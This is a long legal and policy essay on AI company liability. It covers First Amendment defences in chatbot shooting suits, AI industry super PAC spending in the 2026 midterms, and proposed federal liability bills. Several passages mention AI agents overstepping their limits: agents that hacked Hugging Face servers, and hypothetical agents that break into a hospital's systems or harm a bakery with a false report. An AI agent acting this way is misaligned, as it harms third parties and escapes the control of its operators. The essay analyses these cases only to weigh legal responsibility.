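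OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in its defence. Joshi has answered that the company cannot use it to shield its conduct, Law360 reported. No ruling on the point has been reported yet. When it asked the court to dismiss a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

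Joshi's word "conduct" fits some of her claims better than others. Failing to alert anybody is not speech, so the First Amendment should not protect OpenAI from that claim, though OpenAI may still win because it had no duty to warn. A claim that ChatGPT should not have said when the student union was busy is about speech. Tone argues that the law can leave such information alone because readers can judge ideas for themselves. That reasoning does not fit Chabba, who never saw the conversation, but courts have applied the same rule when the victims were bystanders. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in video games as a defective product after a player killed other people.

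However, a video game does not respond to the player's own plans. Tone accepts that courts distinguish between a stranger who explains in general how people rob banks and one who learns that you intend to rob a particular bank and coaches you through it. Joshi's case is therefore much stronger if Ikner's messages, taken together, revealed what he meant to do. If he revealed it gradually over many conversations, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have had a system that could connect them.

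Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States, accusing them of ignoring the shooter's troubling conversations. The suits could give courts another chance to decide whether chatbot conversations are protected speech, according to *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026).

### Claiming the speech and denying the act

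While OpenAI was preparing to defend ChatGPT's output as speech in Florida, it was playing down ChatGPT's abilities in a lawsuit in Illinois. The insurer Nippon Life alleged that ChatGPT gave a woman legal advice that led her to break a settlement and make many hopeless court filings. OpenAI told the judge in May 2026 that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, so it cannot encourage anyone to do anything or have the knowledge that the insurer's claim required. In its filing, OpenAI called ChatGPT "not a person" (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). In 2023, OpenAI had argued in *Walters* that ChatGPT's false statements about the claimant were never published (Akin Gump's *Open AI Moves to Dismiss Defamation Claim in Georgia Federal Court* (2023)).

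The company's positions that ChatGPT's words are speech and that they are mere machine output are compatible if the right to speech belongs to the users, even though it looks as though the company is choosing whichever description helps it. Whether the state may punish a message is a separate question from whose message it is. For example, a cookery book is not a person and cannot know anything or encourage anyone, but the government still may not ban it, because people have a right to read it.

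*Smith v. California* (1959) is a good precedent for a company in this position. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, even though the book was not the bookseller's own speech, because a bookseller who was liable for books he had not read would sell only those he had, and his customers would have fewer to choose from. A developer can likewise argue that it did not choose a particular sentence, and that punishing it for the sentence would still deprive other people of useful answers.

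The comparison with a bookseller has two weaknesses. If a bookseller is not liable for a book, its author can be, but a chatbot's sentence has no other author, so treating the developer like a bookseller may leave nobody responsible for it. Also, *Smith* protected a bookseller who did not know what he was selling, so it would help a developer much less if its own staff had seen the dangerous conversations.

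FIRE's theory that the model transmits its developer's expression is harder to hold consistently. A newspaper that claims an article as its own speech also accepts that it published the article, and it can be liable for libel. A developer that claims ChatGPT's answers as its own expression should have to accept the same responsibility. It could reasonably reply that it expresses itself only through general choices, such as making the model polite or politically neutral, and not through each sentence. But then its speech rights should cover those choices and would not automatically cover an answer about when a student union is busy.

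The users' rights theory depends on the company to defend its users' rights, and sometimes a company has no reason to. In April 2026 a California court ordered OpenAI to cut off one user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks, after a woman complained that he was dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether it matters that the man was not a party to the case and so could not assert his own free speech rights. It should matter, because a right that belongs to users ought to protect them when the company would rather lose a customer than contest an order.

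Speech protection can also create a new gap in responsibility. To leave room for honest mistakes, courts often require proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the danger that it was. That works for newspapers because somebody usually reads an article before it is printed, but usually nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The rule could therefore excuse a developer for almost everything its model writes. Courts could avoid this by asking what the developer knew about the model's tendencies, as they might in a case about intent.

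None of these theories offers much protection for AI agents that act. Tone himself treats OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as a matter for ordinary tort law rather than a First Amendment problem, because it did direct, tangible harm. The agents attacked by writing text commands, as human hackers do, but those commands matter because they took control of servers, whether or not anyone read them.

Tallis's agent is a harder case, because it harmed the bakery by sending a report for people to read. Tallis could call the report its own speech, but that would give it little protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five customers that a builder had filed for bankruptcy, after a 17-year-old working for the agency mistook the bankruptcy of one of the builder's former employees for the builder's own. The Supreme Court let the builder keep its $350,000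 award, most of it punitive damages, without proof that the agency had known the report was false or had been reckless, because the private credit report did not involve a matter of public concern. Rats in a bakery may concern the public more than a builder's finances, so the bakery might have to prove recklessness to win punitive damages. It could still recover its losses by proving that Tallis was careless.

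Tallis's free speech defence does not depend on its being a corporation. If its founder had run the same agent in her own name without incorporating, she would have had the same defence, but the bakery could also have collected from her savings.

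## Political spending by AI companies and their executives

The First Amendment also protects AI companies' spending to elect the legislators who decide those companies' legal obligations. But much of the industry's money in the 2026 midterm elections came from executives and investors, who could have spent it even if corporations had no constitutional rights.

### The legal routes

Federal law has banned corporations from giving money to federal candidates since 1907. A company can set up a political action committee (PAC), but the PAC's money has to come from voluntary gifts, mostly by employees. The PAC can usually give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. In 2026 an executive could give a candidate up to $3,500 of her own money per election.

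These limits do not cover advertisements that no candidate controls. Individuals have had the right to spend unlimited sums independently since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), and corporations since *Citizens United*. Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010) that donors could also give unlimited sums to a group that spends only independently. That ruling led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend any amount if it does not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

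Critics use the term "dark money" for political spending by nonprofits that keep their donors secret. A social welfare organisation, known as a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, may campaign in elections so long as politics is not its main activity, and it generally need not say who funds it. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names.

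Companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs, though their executives may give their own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held such contracts. The ban's reach is less clear when a subsidiary holds the contract.

### Two gifts and one advertisement

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation of AI, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The AI search company Perplexity gave the same committee $100,000 of company money.

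Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future sent $5 million to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races, on 15 December and another $5 million in February. Leading the Future had raised about $50.5 million by the end of 2025, half of it from the Brockmans. If the December transfer drew on each donor's money in proportion to what they had given, about $2.5 million of it came from the Brockmans and about $10,000 from Perplexity.

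Think Big then spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. One of its advertisements attacked Bores over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use, rather than over the law. The advertisement had to name Think Big as its sponsor, but viewers would have had to search the FEC's records to learn about the Brockmans or Perplexity.

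The makers of the advertisements are harder to identify. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). Each committee allegedly sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies that registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). No decision on the complaint has been reported.

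### Company money and personal money

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | Filings name the two men, but some news reports name their investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump | $25 million | Personal |
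| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards | $1 million | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, the network's nonprofit | At least $20 million | Company |
| Meta | Its own committees for state elections | About $65 million planned | Company |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | Company |

It is not always clear whether a political donation comes from a firm or its partners. Federal rules can require a committee to attribute a partnership's donation to individual partners, which may be why Andreessen and Horowitz appear in the filings while reporters credit their firm.

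Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 federal races by late November 2026, according to Citation Needed. This is much less than the $125 million the network said it had raised in the second half of 2025, counting its nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026). Undisclosed gifts to the nonprofits may explain some of the difference, and pledges may explain more. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give a further $25 million in 2026, but they never did.

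Anthropic made its gift to a nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company announced the gift publicly, although the group did not have to disclose it, and barred the group from spending it on elections. The ban on political gifts by federal contractors may be one reason for that condition. The condition does not completely separate the gift from elections, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

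Meta concentrated on the states, where legislatures write most of the law on liability. Its committees had spent $1.6 million by 6 March 2026, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker. Later totals are hard to compile because committees for state elections report largely to state agencies, so the FEC's figures omit much of their spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were putting money into state races by August.

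The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. is also on the public record (Particle.news' *OpenAI Distances Itself From Cofounder’s Political Donations*), but it went to a committee that exists to support Trump rather than any policy on AI. MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million by mid-October, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, so the couple provided less than 6% of its money.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits. Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The first figure covers donations, including those for purposes other than congressional elections, while the second covers super PAC spending on particular candidates.

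### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), the company stated that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had earlier told staff that the company would not fund PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

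Nobody has shown that OpenAI secretly repaid Brockman. If it had, the gift would have been OpenAI's, and hiding that would have been a crime. A weaker connection, such as Brockman having made his fortune at OpenAI, does not make the gift the company's. If it did, every employee's donation would also be the company's, including the more than $200,000 that a group of OpenAI employees said in July they would pool for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the other side.

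An executive's gift isn't necessarily the company's just because it might benefit the company. Amodei's $1 million could help Anthropic if stricter rules hurt its competitors more, but he may simply believe in the rules. Similarly, Brockman's giving in support of light regulation could help OpenAI, but he may simply believe in light regulation.

The company's own conduct is a better test, as it is when a court decides whether someone had apparent authority. OpenAI's June statement should have ended any belief that Brockman was giving on its behalf, but it came nine months after the gift, when Leading the Future had already done much of its spending. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that Lehane was among those who advised on creating the super PAC. It also reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked one of the super PAC's two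 leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

If Lehane did this as part of his job, OpenAI is responsible for helping to set up Leading the Future, even though the company did not fund it. Brockman's money would still not be the company's, and Lehane's role would have no bearing on the gift to MAGA Inc. Half of the money came from Anna Brockman, and an executive's spouse has even less claim to speak for a company than the executive does.

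Brockman accepted that outsiders would connect his donations with OpenAI. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote to staff in June that he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had no plans to give more. The Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. If that is right, OpenAI's employees had more influence over his personal giving than most shareholders have over a company's political donations.

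### Who approves a company's political spending

Officers at most US companies decide on political spending, sometimes under a policy the board has approved. Corporate law treats the decision as ordinary business, like choosing a supplier, so shareholders have no vote on it. A shareholder who sued would face the business judgment rule, which also protects a decision to cut safety spending.

In *Citizens United*, Justice Kennedy wrote that shareholders could correct abuse "through the procedures of corporate democracy", and he expected prompt disclosure on the internet to help them.

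The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson disputed this in *Corporate Political Speech: Who Decides?* (2010). Shareholders cannot object to spending they do not know about, and no general rule requires public companies to disclose it to them. The FEC's records include gifts to super PACs, but gifts to nonprofits may never be made public. Even well-informed shareholders can do little, because they vote on directors, and few would remove a successful board over a donation. Bebchuk and Jackson proposed letting shareholders vote on the political budget, having independent directors oversee it, and requiring companies to disclose gifts made through intermediaries.

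Larry Ribstein, another law professor, replied in 2011 that special rules for corporate political decisions could themselves burden speech. J. W. Verret objected in 2013 that the sums are usually too small to matter to investors. Verret's point has some merit for Meta, whose planned $65 million is a tiny part of its revenue. But a small payment can greatly affect a company if it changes the law on what the company owes, and a shareholder may object to a donation for reasons other than its size.

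Research on whether political spending serves shareholders is mixed. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Alexei Ovtchinnikov found in 2010 that companies whose PACs supported more candidates went on to have higher stock returns. John Coates found in 2012 that, in most industries, politically active companies tended to have weaker shareholder rights and lower valuations. Neither result proves that the spending caused the difference.

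In 2011 Bebchuk, Jackson and other academics asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to require public companies to disclose their political spending. More than a million people commented, but since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the agency from using its budget to finish such a rule. Many large companies now disclose some of their political spending voluntarily, often after pressure from shareholders. Shareholders can also propose resolutions for more disclosure, but most of these fail, and companies can ignore those that pass.

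Kennedy's safeguard works especially badly for AI companies. Meta has public shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it announced its $20 million gift in February 2026. Shareholders also cannot vote on how Brockman spends his own money.

Britain gives shareholders the power that Kennedy assumed they had. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company generally needs its shareholders' approval before it makes political donations of more than £5,000 in a year. Directors who ignore this rule may have to repay the money personally. A similar rule would have changed little at Meta, where Zuckerberg could have approved the spending himself, but he would have had to do so openly.

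### What the donors want on liability

According to Citation Needed, Leading the Future's main aim is a single federal AI framework that would override stronger state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability. This matters to victims because negligence, product liability and most of the consumer protection laws they can use are state law. A federal statute that overrode only AI-specific laws would leave ordinary negligence claims intact, but a broader one could remove them without replacing them.

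The super PAC's backers had opposed state rules before it existed. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposal in Congress to block states from regulating AI for ten years, while Amodei argued publicly against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

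The super PAC's nonprofit, Build American AI, then prepared a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favor of regulating AI at the federal rather than state level (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). Such campaigns can influence a bill without mentioning an election, and voters may never learn who paid for them.

The fight over Bores was only indirectly about liability. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Victims cannot sue under the act, but an incident report could help them prove in a negligence case that a company knew of a danger.

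### The results in November

The AI industry's money mostly went to primaries and safe seats. In the main contested races, its record was poor.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
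| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,426 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
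| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

These figures come mainly from Sataua, Citation Needed and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some totals differ slightly between sources because committees kept filing reports after the election. The day after the vote, Sataua put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million.

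Leading the Future's biggest success, the defeat of Bores, did not clearly help its cause. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future and lost. In South Carolina, the winner, Annie Andrews, used the spending to attack her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

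Win-loss records are a bad measure of what money does, because a committee can improve its record by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

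A national swing can distort the count in the other direction. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* reports that 44% of outside money in the 2026 general election backed winners. In Senate races, however, the figure was 3% for the main Republican super PAC and 100% for the main Democratic one. Those percentages mostly reflect a very good year for Democrats. Leading the Future's losses in South Carolina and Montana may also reflect that swing.

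Experiments and changes in the law provide better evidence of how political spending affects elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have almost no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels and where AI super PACs spent most of their money. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams estimated in 2016 that the end of state bans on corporate political spending after *Citizens United* raised Republican candidates' chances of winning legislative seats in those states by about four percentage points.

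Money may also affect politicians who never face an attack. In another experiment, published by Kalla and Broockman in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior staff or members of Congress were more than three times as likely to attend when the office learned that the visitors were donors. White argues that much of the crypto industry's influence came from legislators' fear of its super PACs, a fear that the losses of 2026 should reduce. A legislator considering sponsoring a liability bill might still notice that Bores faced $8.2 million of hostile spending, even if he would have lost without it.

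### Montana's attempt to take the power away

On 3 November 2026, about 65% of Montana voters approved Initiative 194, a law meant to stop corporations from spending on elections, according to Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026). Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points two years earlier, so the measure had support well beyond the left.

An ordinary ban on corporate campaign spending would have been struck down. Montana voters had passed one in 1912, when copper companies dominated the state's politics, and the state's highest court upheld it after *Citizens United*. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), five votes to four, without hearing argument.

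Montana's Initiative 194 instead changes the powers that state law gives corporations. These powers include owning property and making contracts, but the initiative leaves out spending money on elections. Supporters say a state can define corporate powers this way without violating the First Amendment, while critics doubt the Supreme Court will agree (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*). The supporters' argument relies on the grant theory of the corporation.

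The main objection is that a state may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Kennedy applied this principle to corporations in *Citizens United* when he rejected the argument that the legal advantages of incorporation justify limits on corporate speech. Critics can argue that if Montana may withhold the power to pay for election advertisements, it may also withhold the power to criticise the governor. Supporters can answer that every shareholder and executive remains free to speak, and that the state does not take away a right by declining to grant a power.

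The critics' argument will probably prevail in the current Supreme Court, because the initiative would have almost the same effect as the ban the Court struck down in 2012. The Court has also continued to narrow the reasons that can justify campaign finance limits. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) and *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), it held that limits may target only the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of such an exchange, and not the general influence of wealthy donors. The initiative also applies to nonprofit corporations, so it would bar political spending by groups like Citizens United.

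OpenAI and Meta are Delaware corporations, so Montana cannot rewrite their charters. Montana can set conditions on outside companies that do business there, but it probably cannot require them to give up speech. A change in Delaware law would apply to far more companies, but Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from incorporation fees and has little reason to drive companies away.

No court ruling on the initiative had been reported by early December. Because the initiative is an ordinary law and not a constitutional amendment, Montana's legislature could also amend or repeal it. In November, voters in four states voted on measures to limit the influence of corporations and wealthy donors, according to TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026). Legislators in Hawaii have considered a bill based on the same theory as Montana's initiative.

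Laws like Montana's, if the courts upheld them across the country, could stop election spending by Meta and Perplexity but would have much less effect on Leading the Future's donors. Of the $75.5 million that the committee itself had raised by the end of March 2026, $75 million came in the names of Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans. Even if the committee could no longer operate, each of the four could still pay for advertisements directly.

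## Bills that would change who is liable

Members of Congress have drafted bills on what AI companies should owe the people they harm. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to companies whose agents break into computers. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for some harm even if they had been careful.

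### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin previewed his bill at a hearing where three parents testified about the harm chatbots had done to their children, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley argued that because parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, they should be able to sue the maker of a defective AI system.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would settle whether software is a product. A victim could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling or distributing it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

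The bill defines "design" and "harm" broadly. A system's design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not argue that its model's ability to hack was not part of the design. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the bill would cover the bakery's lost contracts, which the EU's product liability directive does not. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards.

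Deployers would get much more protection. A deployer would be liable only if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case. A deployer that paid in the developer's place could claim the money back, but this right would often be worthless because the developer would be bankrupt or out of reach. A more useful provision would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability in contracts with deployers.

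Tallis would probably count as a developer as well as a deployer. Orrin built the model, but Tallis built the agent, and the bill covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own commercial use.

The bill is poorly suited to attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It lets attorneys general, "an individual" or a class of individuals sue, and a company is not an individual. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so a court might read the list as including companies, but on the plain wording Hugging Face could not sue. The bakery's owner could sue only if she had never incorporated. The strict liability provision also depends on the system's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

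### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 29 September 2026, Hawley announced plans for another bill, this one about hacking, and he promoted it the next day at a Senate hearing he chaired. Several senators from both parties said at the hearing that the makers and users of advanced AI should face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then deny being responsible for it. He had invited Sam Altman, who declined to attend.

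The bill that Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which currently requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the most detailed summary of its terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Whoever runs an AI agent (the operator) would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases.

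Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) instead describes the test for developers as "reckless design". The difference matters because a developer that only "should have known" about a risk may have been careless without being reckless. Congress seldom makes carelessness a serious crime, and the CFAA's longer sentences are meant for people who break in on purpose.

OpenAI could hardly have denied under either standard that it knew its agents could hack, because it was testing their hacking skills. The dispute would have been over its safeguards. But the Constitution forbids punishing anyone under a criminal law passed after the act, so the bill could not make the July attack a crime.

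Johnson reported that Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a CFAA charge under the present law, doubts that amending it would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could write a neutral version that covered anyone who released software capable of breaking into computers and did not take reasonable safeguards. That version might also apply to security researchers, who publish such software so that others can test their defences.

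At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already lets some victims sue, but they must show that the defendant broke it, so they face the same problem of proving intent as a prosecutor. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI kills or seriously injures someone.

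### The CLAIM Act and two drafts friendlier to developers

Trahan's draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so a victim would not need to find out whether the developer had done anything wrong.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | What the other side must prove | Who could bring a case | Is reasonable care a defence? |
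|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and that it caused the harm | Individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Yes against a claim of carelessness, no against a claim of a dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | For a developer, poor safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | Federal and state attorneys general | Yes, for developers |
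| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm, but not carelessness | Injured third parties | No |

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still pass stronger protections. By contrast, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would shield developers from some civil suits over AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors, use in their work, and would stop states from making their own rules on that liability. A patient harmed by bad AI advice might then be able to sue only the doctor who followed it. PYMNTS contrasts Lummis's bill with a broader proposal to block state AI laws, including those on how companies design their systems.

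Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, and this provision may matter most to victims because they sue mostly under state law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded the provision's wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

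### An accident that reasonable care did not prevent

The proposals differ most when nobody has been careless. Suppose Tallis runs a new agent, again built on Orrin's model, to look up hygiene records. Both companies have tested it, restricted its access and monitored it as well as anyone could reasonably expect. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers to find a report on the hospital's kitchen. No patient is hurt, but the hospital spends $3 million on repairs.

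| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Present law | The hospital bears most or all of the loss, because it cannot prove negligence |
| AI LEAD Act | Orrin is liable if its model was unreasonably dangerous, but the hospital may have no right to sue under the Act |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody is liable, because Orrin had reasonable safeguards and Tallis had no warning |
| CLAIM Act | Orrin pays |
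| Ohm's strict liability proposal | Nobody pays, because the attack did not kill or seriously injure anyone |

The result under the AI LEAD Act depends on how the court reads "unreasonably dangerous". Orrin probably loses if the test is what a buyer would expect, since nobody who orders a search of public records expects a break-in. It probably wins if the test is whether it could reasonably have built a safer model, and strict liability under the Act would then be much like negligence. The bill explicitly requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for a claim of careless design, but not for a claim that the product was dangerously defective, which favours the hospital's argument.

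Small changes to the facts could change who bears the loss. If a patient died because the computers were down, Ohm's rule would make both companies liable to the family. If Orrin went bankrupt, the AI LEAD Act would make Tallis liable in its place. If Orrin had skipped the monitoring to save money, it could be liable under every rule in the table except Ohm's, which would still require a death or serious injury.

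### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, argue that it would work better, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

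A decent argument for this position is that judges can apply an old principle such as reasonable care to a technology that Congress did not foresee, while a statute about today's agents may be out of date in two years. Ohm, who wants new legislation, praised the common law for this flexibility and told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already support civil cases.

But flexible law takes a long time to become clear. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminated. Character Technologies settled before any appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell models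 to do.

Bessent also seems to want more liability than existing law provides. He told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Creators are now mostly liable only if they were careless or sold something defective. Making them liable for whatever they build would be closer to Trahan's draft than to the law Bessent was defending.

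Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing worried more about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Liability would certainly cost AI companies money, but victims bear that cost now, and the question is whether companies should pass it on to strangers to grow faster.

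### Strict liability and small developers

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm those systems cause. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix the model.

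The point about evidence is strong for someone like the bakery's owner, who could not afford experts to go through Orrin's training records. It is weaker for a state attorney general, who can demand documents and pay people to read them. The institute's rule also covers only catastrophes, so it applies just when a developer is least likely to be able to pay. Without compulsory insurance, it would do less to prevent disasters than its supporters hope.

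The main objection to broader strict liability is that it would drive out small and open-source developers. Suppose a start-up gives away a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. Its expected liability is

0.1% × $10 million = $10,000.

A company that sold the model could add this to the price. The start-up earns nothing from the model, so it might stop publishing it even if it was worth $1 million to users.

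The AI LEAD Act does not exempt small or open-source developers, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include ordinary software. It excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, unless the developer should reasonably have anticipated the change. This condition could be a serious problem for anyone who publishes an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own computers. People are well known to remove the safeguards from such models, so a court could decide that the developer should have anticipated the change.

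A small American business that deployed a Chinese developer's open-weight model could have to pay for the model's defects itself if the developer ignored US courts. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the US to receive legal papers, but that would not make them pay a judgment.

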